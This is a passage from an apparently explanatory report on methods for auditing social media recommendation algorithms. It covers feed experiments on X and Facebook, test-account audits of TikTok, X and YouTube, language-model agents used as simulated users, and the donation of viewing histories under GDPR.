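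The 20% can't be compared with the 167% for Canada's Conservatives on Twitter, because the two studies measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues measured the share of posts in a feed, while Huszár and colleagues counted the people who saw at least one tweet by a particular group of politicians.

Posts in the ranked feed were also far more popular, with a median of 933 likes compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Some of those likes probably came from the promotion itself, since a post that more people see has more chances to be liked.

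### Why right-leaning accounts gained

Perhaps no one intended the algorithm to promote conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that it promoted engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative.

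Feeds from a few months earlier give this explanation some support. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans, which another team had collected in February 2023. To balance the sample, they matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press had 40 fewer viewers in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, and The New York Times had 33 fewer. Right-leaning accounts gained viewers overall in the ranked feeds, including among Democrats.

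The advantage of right-leaning over neutral accounts disappeared when the researchers controlled for features such as how often an account posted content that stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Left-leaning accounts still lost viewers after the same controls. Politics may still have contributed to the right's gains. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if leaning made no difference. If he chose accounts for their politics and his attention then spread their posts, controlling for his attention removes part of the effect of political leaning.

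### Effects on users and on the baseline

Gauthier and colleagues also used the surveys to test whether the feeds affected users' political views. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, those moved to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their political views.

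One explanation is that ranking changes whom people follow. Among those newly moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If they switched ranking off, they would still see posts from those accounts. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off, although unrecorded traits could still account for it.

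The change in followed accounts also makes a chronological feed a less reliable baseline. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of participants who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of participants who had not. Three quarters of the participants had used the ranked feed before the study. Their chronological feeds probably already included accounts they had found through the algorithm, so comparing the two feeds may understate how much X promoted conservative posts over the years. Twitter's chronological group was a better baseline in this respect because its members had never had a ranked home timeline, although they too received suggestions of whom to follow.

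### Who ran the extension, and when

The extension recorded what X would show someone on a desktop computer but nothing from the phone app, so the researchers could not tell whether the same person's phone feed was different. They also could not tell how many of the 100 posts the person would normally have scrolled to. The extension collected data only twice, once at each survey. For the seven weeks in between, the researchers relied on participants' own reports that they had stayed on their assigned tab. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, 89% were on the right tab when it collected data.

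Only about one in eight participants ran the extension at either survey. People who agree to install software that copies their feed may use X differently from those who refuse. Random assignment makes the experiment's two groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of X's users. Participants were about 50 years old on average, and 58% had a college degree. The comparison of a person's two feeds is sound for those who took part, but the exact percentages could differ for younger users or people outside the United States.

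The data are also more than three years old. In 2025 X brought its language model Grok into the system that moderates, labels and ranks posts (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*), so the 2023 figures cannot be used to establish what X promotes today. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used test accounts in November 2024 and found that the ranked feed again favoured right-leaning posts.

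### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments

An algorithm can also change while a study is under way, an issue that led to public argument over an experiment Meta ran with outside academics on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a randomly chosen share of consenting users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December. The lead author's school, Princeton SPIA (2023), reported about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

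People with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, while exposure to uncivil content was lower by almost half. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation. They tested only the effect of switching ranking off, which had no measurable political effect on X either.

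In a letter published in Science in September 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some of them to push down unreliable news. The original paper had not reported these changes. They affected the ranked feed, which was the experiment's baseline, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. Using a separate dataset from Meta, the critics found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election and rose again the following March.

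In the original study, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 0.591 times as large. As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, without them it would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or 0.78 times the chronological feed's share. The ranked feed would still have had a 22% lower share of untrustworthy content, but the difference between the feeds would have been almost halved.

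The true correction could be smaller or larger. The period after the election covers only a little more than half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. The critics used ratings of news outlets, while the original study used sources with at least two reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation could have masked part of the drop. They could not separate the effect of the emergency changes from everything else that happened after the election, and Meta has not published the timing and effect of most of them.

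The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their conclusions stood. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures, according to the Courthouse News article *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project had asked to observe its work independently, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

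The reply is correct about the experiment, because random assignment still gives a fair comparison between two groups over the same three months, even if one of the feeds changes. But the critics are right that the result does not describe Facebook in an ordinary month, and readers needed to know about the changes to see that.

The argument also showed how much the academics depended on Meta. The company funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Another paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, explains that Meta wrote the code that processed the raw platform data, and that the outside researchers reviewed it. Those researchers had the final word on the text. Wagner called the studies rigorous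 but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Researchers who work without the platform still face the risk of unannounced changes, since Gauthier and colleagues could not know whether X altered its ranking during their seven-week study.

### What company logs and browser extensions record

Twitter's logs covered both phones and computers and recorded which tweets stayed on the screen. They also covered enough people to study single accounts and even fairly obscure posts. If ranking made no difference, a post seen by one in 5,000 users on a platform with 100 million users would have about 200 viewers in a 1% chronological group and 800 in a 4% ranked group, enough to measure its amplification ratio to within about 16 percentage points. A random panel of 784 people would have only a 15% chance of including anyone who saw the post, and an extension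 that saves 100 posts at a time would miss some of those sightings. Gauthier and colleagues could measure how common conservative posts were, but they had too few people to follow a particular post. X's public view counts can't replace this data because they don't separate views in the two feeds.

Twitter's logs contained no survey answers, so Huszár and colleagues could not tell whether seeing more of a party's tweets changed anyone's opinions. The logs also did not show what the same person would have seen in the other feed, which the extension used in the X study recorded directly. Other academics with money for volunteers can repeat the X study as long as X offers both tabs. Repeating the Twitter study would require the company's logs and a group of users whose feeds the company had left unranked for years.

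Outsiders could not use Twitter's data to look for small audiences either. To protect readers' privacy, the company offered researchers daily audience figures for only the top 150 news outlets. The smallest daily audience in the file was 102 people.

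## Test accounts that record what they are recommended

Researchers who have neither a company's logs nor the money to pay thousands of volunteers can use test accounts, also called sock puppets. They can see how the recommendations change if the user is 16 instead of 21, or has watched Republican videos instead of Democratic ones. Some researchers also use test accounts to check whether a platform's research API returns the items that users see.

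### A matched comparison, step by step

In December 2025 Solarova and colleagues used test accounts to check whether TikTok targets minors with commercial videos. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer things such as a person's interests.

The researchers created the accounts in pairs. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and interest and connected from Germany. The researchers kept the age gap small so that any difference in recommendations would reflect the legal status of a minor and not the tastes of another generation.

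On the first day, each account searched for terms such as "skincare" and watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interest. For the next ten days, the two accounts in a pair scrolled through TikTok's main feed for an hour a day, at the same time. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's title and description to classify whether it matched the account's interest. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos classified as matching and skipped the rest. The program recorded the skipped videos too.

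A second model then examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four groups: formal advertisements, which someone had paid TikTok to show; disclosed advertisements, which the creator had labelled as commercial; undisclosed advertisements, which the creator had not labelled; and videos with no commercial purpose. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model on 102 of them and the other on 100. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because its feeds had filled with AI-made satire and Pakistani politics that the model often mislabelled. That left 7,095 videos from six accounts, two each for beauty, fitness and gaming.

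The comparison between two such accounts measures the platform's response to the one thing that differs. Morosini and colleagues write it as a difference between two averages:

effect = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of advertisements in the feed. S is something the platform can see about the user, here a stated age of 16 (s₁) or 21 (s₀). π is the rule the account follows, which must be the same in both terms, though the resulting actions can differ. If TikTok shows the adult account more fitness videos, that account will like more of them, and those likes will alter its later recommendations. The effect includes all such consequences of the stated age.

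The result does not describe what the public sees, because it does not show how many 16-year-olds like beauty videos or how they behave when they find one. Test accounts are also a poor way to find items shown to few people, since each account adds only one user to the sample.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The figures below combine the three accounts of each age group:

| | Minors | Adults |
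|---|---|---|
| Videos recorded | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal advertisements | 28 | 515 |
| Of these, matching the account's interest | 4 (14%) | 109 (21%) |
| Disclosed and undisclosed advertisements | 237 | 566 |
| Of these, matching the account's interest | 217 (92%) | 450 (80%) |

Formal advertisements made up about 1% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults'. The ban on profiling covers only these advertisements, and nearly all the other commercial videos shown to the minors' accounts matched their interests.

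Some advertisements would match an account's interest by chance, so Solarova and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the percentage of advertisements on the same topic among those shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of 148 disclosed and undisclosed advertisements were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 for the other two minors, a difference of 86 percentage points. The difference was 84 points for fitness and 93 for gaming.

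The researchers stress that these differences are five to eight times those for adults' formal advertisements, which were between 10 and 16 points. But that comparison varies the kind of advertising as well as the age group. For adults' disclosed and undisclosed advertisements, the differences were between 60 and 87 points, so most of the contrast comes from the kind of advertisement. An account that likes every beauty video it is shown will get more beauty videos, many of them commercial. The legal problem remains, because ordinary recommendation delivers unlabelled advertising in a way that the law forbids for paid advertising.

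The finding that TikTok obeys the ban is weaker because it depends on only 28 advertisements. One of the 21 shown to the beauty account matched that account's interest, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account matched its interest. The researchers declined to conclude anything from those seven, but 21 advertisements shown to one account are also little evidence that profiling is absent.

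TikTok's rules make creators responsible for labelling. According to its help pages, TikTok also flags videos with signs of commercial intent, such as discount codes. But the researchers found videos with thousands of impressions in which creators mentioned a brand partnership, and TikTok had taken no visible action on them.

### Political leaning on X, set by whom an account follows

Auditors can enter a test account's age at registration, but giving it a political leaning is harder. Two audits around the 2024 US election did this in different ways. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) set up 120 accounts on X in four groups of 30. The left-leaning accounts followed ten left-of-centre news outlets and four Democratic accounts, including Kamala Harris's. The right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent right-of-centre outlets and Republican accounts. A balanced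 group followed moderate outlets from both sides and both parties' candidates, and a neutral group followed nobody.

From 2 October to 19 November, a program collected each test account's "For You" feed four times a day, for a total of 9.79 million posts. The test accounts never liked or opened anything, because the researchers wanted to see how the feed responded to the followed accounts alone, without a feedback loop.

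The audit examined posts by authors the account did not follow, which made up between 56% and 62% of the feeds of the three groups that followed anyone. A chronological feed contains no such posts, so Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the baseline instead. They measured how often an author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving less weight to posts further down the feed. In a feed of 500 posts, the first counted as about 1, the hundredth as 0.3 and the two-hundredth as 0.09. They based these weights on the assumption that the top 20% of posts get 70% of the attention, a figure borrowed from research on how views divide among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, not on how attention divides among posts in a feed.

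Both partisan groups saw more of authors who shared their politics, and less of opposing authors, than the balanced group did. For authors who gained exposure, the average gain was 37% in the left-leaning accounts and 30% in the right-leaning ones. The formula adds 1 to both exposure figures before dividing, which shrinks the result for authors who rarely appear. If an author's weighted count doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 posts, for example, the formula gives a gain of 33% rather than 100%. These percentages also can't be compared with Twitter's own amplification ratios, because the baseline here is another personalised feed.

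The neutral accounts showed what X recommended to a newcomer who followed nobody. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors got 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors got 13%. For the top 100 authors, the figures were 31% and 21%. This part of the study has no matched comparison, so it can't show whether X would have treated identical posts from the left worse. Right-leaning authors may have posted more in those weeks or attracted more engagement.

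### Political leaning on TikTok, set by what an account watches

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so which accounts a user follows matters less. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their test accounts a political leaning through the videos each account watched. The team's preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the method in detail.

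Each week from the end of April 2024 until the election, the researchers created 21 accounts located in New York, Texas or Georgia. On their first day, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos favourable to the Democrats, nine watched up to 400 favourable to the Republicans, and three skipped this stage. All 21 then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of the 567 runs, 323 were usable. The researchers compared accounts in pairs from the same state and week, cut both to the same number of videos, and discarded pairs with fewer than 150 videos each.

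The accounts received 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. Only 23% of the videos had an English transcript. Three language models classified these transcripts, and a majority vote determined whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. The researchers compared the videos that had English transcripts with a large sample of those that didn't and found no significant difference in the balance between the parties.

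Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These figures come from the published version, as reported in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The preprint gave 11.8% instead of 11.5%. The gap appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos that attacked the other party.

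Republican videos might have been more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds that chose videos according to likes, comments, shares or followers, and none produced as large a skew. TikTok may also use signals that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch. The researchers calculate that a hidden signal could explain the result only if it differed between the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did. The strength of this evidence depends on how much likes differed. If the two sides' videos had almost the same number of likes, a gap 98 times as large might not be extraordinary.

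The two groups of accounts may also have differed in more than party. The largest Democratic channels the researchers identified belonged mostly to politicians, talk shows and news organisations, whereas more of the Republican ones belonged to independent influencers. If the videos that the accounts watched on the first day had a similar mix, TikTok could have detected a preference for television clips in one group and for people talking to a camera in the other. The experiment shows that TikTok responded differently to two viewing histories. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), has a title that readers could easily take as a statement about what American voters saw, which the accounts could not measure.

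### Russian and Kyrgyz on YouTube

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. The researchers first spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek, where parents worried that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. They then tested whether YouTube's recommendations contributed to this. They used a fresh browser profile for each session instead of an account, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos by hand, with two students per video and a third to settle disagreements.

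New visitors to YouTube's home page saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones, both in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Each place had 232 visits, and the small excess of Russian videos in Kochkor was not quite statistically significant.

Searches produced a clearer difference. The researchers entered 59 search terms popular for children's interests and 85 for adults', each in its original form, in Kyrgyz and in Russian. The odds of a Kyrgyz result were 0.12 times as high for the children's terms as for the adults'. If 40% of the results for the adults' terms had been in Kyrgyz, the children's share would have been about 7%. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", returned mostly Russian videos.

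In the last experiment, a browser played ten videos and then followed recommendations for eight steps. After ten Russian children's videos, the recommendations stayed mostly Russian. After ten Kyrgyz children's videos, they were mainly Kyrgyz at first, but by the eighth step English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. This shift did not occur if the browser had first played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, as on a phone that a parent hands to a child. The researchers therefore advise families to share devices.

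The audit does not establish why Kyrgyz did so poorly. Escher and colleagues point out that just two channels offer more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's videos. That would last one child for years, but Russian videos could still outnumber Kyrgyz ones many times over. They also argue that if supply determined what was recommended, English would dominate, since it is the most common language of uploads. This is not convincing, because an algorithm that uses location would probably favor Russian over English in Bishkek. Their better argument is that popularity would not excuse the outcome. YouTube has said that its responsibility to users and society can override signals such as clicks and viewing time.

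The same design failed in Algeria, where the researchers expected YouTube to promote French over local languages. It mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this result because they had done no fieldwork there.

### AI agents as test users

All these accounts followed simple scripts. Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose how an account reacted to each post on X. They wrote 14 personas, with demographic details drawn from US census data and political outlooks from a Pew Research Center typology. One persona was a white Hispanic man in Arizona, aged 30 to 49, with an associate's degree and the outlook that Pew calls "Ambivalent Right". The prompt included Pew's description of that group.

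For each post, the program sent the model the persona, the post's text and author, and its like, repost and reply counts. The model restated the post, explained its reaction and chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The program then carried out the choice. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but only 826 worked. These ran for an average of 13 days each between 5 and 28 November 2024, with four sessions a day in the ranked feed and four in the chronological one.

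Toxic posts were 39% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, posts that set groups against each other were 32% more common, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common. Left-leaning posts were 6% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. For left-leaning personas, the ranked feed had 80% more toxic posts than the chronological feed, while for right-leaning personas the difference was not significant. Only about 4% of posts in the chronological feed were toxic.

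The design also let the researchers change what X could observe without changing how the agent behaved. They divided the copies of each persona into four groups, left one unchanged, and gave the others a different stated age, a name suggesting another gender, or a different location. Averaged over all personas, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. X may therefore respond to these details differently for different people, but groups of about 15 accounts were too small to show which people, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

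The researchers did not compare the agents' behaviour with that of real users, and some of what the agents did looks odd. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. The model also judged each post with no memory of earlier ones. X probably treats opening the replies as a sign of interest, even if the reader dislikes the post. A left-wing agent that keeps opening the replies to hostile posts could therefore receive more of them, which might explain part of the 80%.

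Morosini and colleagues accept that they do not know how well GPT-4o imitates people on social media, but argue that the method needs only consistent behaviour that is realistic enough to trigger personalisation. Any fixed bias, they say, cancels out when two copies of a persona differ in one detail. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to both copies, but if X reacts to a user's age mainly when that user opens a lot of replies, a bias in how often GPT-4o opens replies would not cancel.

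Gauthier and colleagues gave a browser extension to real users in 2023, and its data offer a rough check on the agents' results, though not on their behaviour. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the users' ranked feeds, close to the agents' 23%. But liberal posts made up 32% of the users' chronological feeds and only 6.5% of the agents'. Part of that gap must come from different definitions, as the agent study counted only posts that clearly took a side. Even so, an agent's feed is a poor guide to the mix of posts in a real person's feed.

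### Realism, numbers and feeds that change

The scripted accounts were even less lifelike. Those on X collected between 2,000 and 3,000 posts a day without reacting to any, and the TikTok accounts in the election audit watched up to 400 partisan videos in a day. Each account in the advertising audit had only one interest, whereas real teenagers have several. Such extreme behaviour helps show whether an algorithm responds to a signal, but not how strongly it responds to ordinary users, so figures such as 86 percentage points should not be applied to them.

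Accounts with identical settings receive different feeds, as Mosnar and colleagues found on TikTok, so comparing two accounts picks up chance differences as well as the effect of the changed input. Suppose the share of political videos varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one account of each kind, the difference between them has a standard error of 14 points. With 30 of each, as in the X study, the standard error of the difference in averages falls to 2.6 points. The advertising audit had one account for each combination of age and interest, and its significance tests treated every advertisement as independent, although dozens came from the same feed. The gaps for undisclosed advertising are large enough that these problems don't matter much, but the smaller gaps for formal advertising are less certain.

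The two TikTok audits ran both sides of each comparison at the same time, so a change in the algorithm during the study would have affected both. The results can still become outdated. Ye and colleagues note that about half of a typical "For You" feed came from accounts the user did not follow, up from 37% in 2023, so audits done a year apart may describe rather different products.

### Terms of service

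Automated accounts can break a platform's terms of service, and platforms close them. TikTok shut down some of the accounts in the election audit, and after 11 November 2024 it stepped up its bot detection. The researchers had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January but had to stop.

Test accounts can also affect other people. The AI agents on X wrote no posts, but they liked posts about 14,000 times in the weeks after an election, and each like is a signal to the ranking model. Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts low to limit such effects. The accounts used by Ye and colleagues did not interact with posts at all.

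Morosini and colleagues defend their breach of X's terms by citing a US court decision in a case brought by researchers, and say a law clinic reviewed their approach. That case was about criminal liability under a hacking law, so it does not stop a platform from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. Solarova and colleagues rely on Article 40(12) of the DSA, which they read as permitting such breaches in research on systemic risks, including research on whether platforms obey the ban on profiling minors. That provision concerns access to publicly accessible data and does not mention fictitious accounts, so a platform could dispute their reading.

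## Viewing histories that users obtain by law and give to researchers

Platforms can close a researcher's test accounts, but EU law requires them to give real users a copy of their own records on request. Users can then give the copy to researchers, which is called data donation. A donated history includes viewing in the phone app, which browser extensions don't record, and viewing from before the study began.

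### The right to a copy

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond, and must also tell them why it uses the data, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) explains that users don't have to give a reason for asking, so they are free to request the file in order to donate it. Article 20 adds a right to portability, which lets users take data to another company in a format that software can read.

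Large platforms usually meet their access and portability duties with a single downloadable file. *Needle in the Haystack* (2023) describes requests to 27 online services, six of which never answered. None had a separate function for portability. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all the major services it covered, but the amount of data they provided varied greatly.

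The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest technology companies, goes further. Article 6(9) requires these companies to give users, and third parties they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. Researchers could in principle be such third parties. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Draft guidelines from the EDPB and European Commission (2025) on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together describe the two laws as complementary. In March the European Commission (2026) said it expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year.

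The UK kept the GDPR's right of access after leaving the EU, and Brazil and California have comparable rights. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Platforms often provide the file there anyway, but they can stop wherever no law requires it. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) obtained files from users in four EU countries, the UK, Brazil, the US and India. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 92 of the 107 TikTok donors lived in the US.

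### One TikTok file, from request to analysis

Suppose Ana wants to donate her TikTok history. She requests her data in the app's settings and chooses JSON, a format that programs read easily, instead of plain text. A few days later TikTok notifies her that the file is ready, and she has four or five days to download it. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, list what it contains:

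- the link to each video she viewed and the time she started watching it;
- her likes, favourites and shares, with times;
- her searches and comments, with times, but not which video each comment was on;
- the accounts she follows and the accounts that follow her;
- her settings and interests, and information about advertisers that targeted her;
- her logins, profile, private messages, uploads and purchases.

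When a user opens their data file on the donation page that Zannettou and colleagues built, the page removes private messages, profile details and IP addresses on the user's own device, before the researchers receive anything. Donors received $5 for their viewing history, which they had to include. They could add most other fields for another $1 each, and nearly all of them did.

Because the history contains only links and times, a program visits each link to collect the video's description, creator, length and number of likes. It then estimates how long Ana watched from the time at which the next video started, as in this invented extract:

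| Video started | Length of video | Time until next video | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | 40 seconds | 3 seconds | Ana skipped it |
| 21:04:13 | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | She watched it one and a half times |
| 21:04:58 | 25 seconds | 86 minutes | She watched some or all of it, then stopped using TikTok |

Researchers decide whether a gap is a break by fitting a statistical model with two overlapping distributions, one for viewing times and one for breaks. They set the threshold at the length where a gap is equally likely to be either. Zannettou and colleagues arrived at 105 seconds, and Yang and colleagues at 181. The method cannot detect short interruptions, so if Ana looks away for a minute while a video repeats, that minute counts as viewing time.

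### What the file leaves out

TikTok's main feed shows one video at a time, and the viewing history includes videos the user swiped past, so it comes close to a record of what the algorithm recommended. YouTube's home page shows many thumbnails at once, but the history lists only the videos the user played. If someone watched no political videos, an auditor can't tell whether YouTube showed them none or they ignored the ones it showed. The history also doesn't record where on the page a video appeared.

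Hase and colleagues point out that the files do not show whether the platform recommended an item or the user found it another way, such as through a friend's message. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, gives the example of a series of body-image videos at 11 pm, which could be a harmful rabbit hole or a deliberate search. The search times in TikTok's file help a little, because a video opened seconds after a search for "diet" probably came from that search, but they don't help identify videos opened from a friend's link. TikTok's viewing history also doesn't mark advertisements, whereas YouTube and Instagram identify them.

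None of the three platforms explains in the file why a user saw a particular advertisement. The right of access includes meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in September 2026, states that showing someone specific content through a recommender system may be such a decision, particularly when the consequences can be serious. A user shown a stream of self-harm videos might therefore be entitled to an explanation, but the guidelines do not establish a right to one for every recommendation.

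Some videos disappear before researchers can look at them. Zannettou and colleagues retrieved details for 83% of the videos in the histories they studied, and Yang and colleagues for 88%. If platforms remove harmful videos more often than others, an audit will underestimate how much harmful content people saw. Suppose 1% of the videos people saw broke TikTok's rules, and by the time of the study TikTok has removed 80% of those, while 12% of the others are gone. Only 0.23% of the remaining videos would be ones that broke the rules.

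The length of the history varies too. Karnam and colleagues examined the files of 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days. Some histories covered about 180 days and others about 455, even within the same EU country. More recently, Wedel and Ohme report in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* that TikTok typically provides three months of history and Instagram only seven days.

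Karnam and colleagues also tested whether the files were complete for the period they covered. Their test accounts watched 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly thirty sessions per platform, and the researchers compared their own logs with the files. TikTok's files contained every view and like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the activity. Instagram's omitted videos watched in Reels, its short-video feed. The accounts used a desktop computer and watched every video for at least 15 seconds, so the test doesn't show whether TikTok's phone app records a video that someone swipes away immediately. In the earlier donations to Zannettou and colleagues, two months of likes were missing from all 347 files, probably because of a fault in TikTok's logging.

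### What donated histories have shown

Those 347 files contained 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022. The researchers recruited the donors through Twitter and Facebook advertisements. The median donor watched about 90 videos a day, and donors left 55% of videos unfinished. Only 10% of views were of videos from accounts the donor already followed. This share stayed about the same over a donor's first 120 days of activity, although the average number of followed accounts rose from 40 to 350. TikTok therefore seems to limit how much of the feed comes from followed accounts.

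Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same files to estimate how much of the feed was personalised. They counted a video as personalised if it was connected to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. By this definition, 30% to 50% of users' first thousand videos were personalised. The researchers checked the method against five test accounts and a randomised baseline. But a shared hashtag does not prove that the like caused the recommendation, and TikTok can match a video to a user without a shared hashtag.

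In this analysis, likes and follows had the most influence on personalisation. Mosnar and colleagues, who used test accounts in 2025, found that watching a video had the most influence and following an account the second most. The algorithm may have changed between the two studies, or the two methods may measure different things. Real users tend to watch, like and follow the same sort of video, so it is hard to separate the influence of each action, but a test account can do one of them at a time.

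The Washington Post used donated histories to study how easily a topic leaves the feed. Nearly 900 American TikTok users sent in histories totaling 14.8 million videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), which republished the story. The journalists sorted the videos by topic using keywords in transcripts and on-screen text. For each mental health video, they compared the number of videos on that topic among the previous 50 and the next 50. They averaged the change separately for videos that users had watched almost to the end and for those they had skipped.

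The Post reported that it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics. The figure would be 2.2 if, for example, watching one video added 0.22 videos on the topic to the next 50 and skipping one removed 0.10.

TikTok said the method was incomplete and did not reflect how its recommendations work. The company gave no details in the article, but there are reasons for caution. People don't choose at random which videos to finish. Someone who just learned they may have ADHD might finish one video about it, search for more and like several, and the calculation attributes the whole increase to the first video. Using the same method for every topic removes errors that affect all topics equally, but mental health may be affected differently. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested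 that people may want the topic only sometimes. If they watch such videos on some days and skip them on others, the algorithm receives inconsistent signals.

The Post's histories came from people using TikTok themselves, which avoids a weakness of an earlier investigation that used a programmed account. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that a test account programmed to linger on sad videos received a "deluge of depressing content" within half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch. But the histories contain no baseline feed, so they can't show how much TikTok promoted mental health videos overall.

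### Who donates, and what weighting can correct

Far more people say they will donate than manage to do so. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (2024), Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues asked 913 German Facebook users for two small files; 725 agreed and 345 succeeded. Of the 41 people who answered when asked why they had not donated, 34 reported technical problems. Yang and colleagues had to turn away 32 people whose files were in the wrong format and 48 whose histories covered too few days. CSS-Recens' *Data Collection Process* (2023) reports even lower rates for a Hungarian project.

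| Study | People asked | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues, Facebook, Germany | 913 | 38% |
| Yang and colleagues, TikTok, mainly US donors | 1,590 | 7% |
| Wedel and Ohme, TikTok, Germany, 2024 | 845 | 6% |
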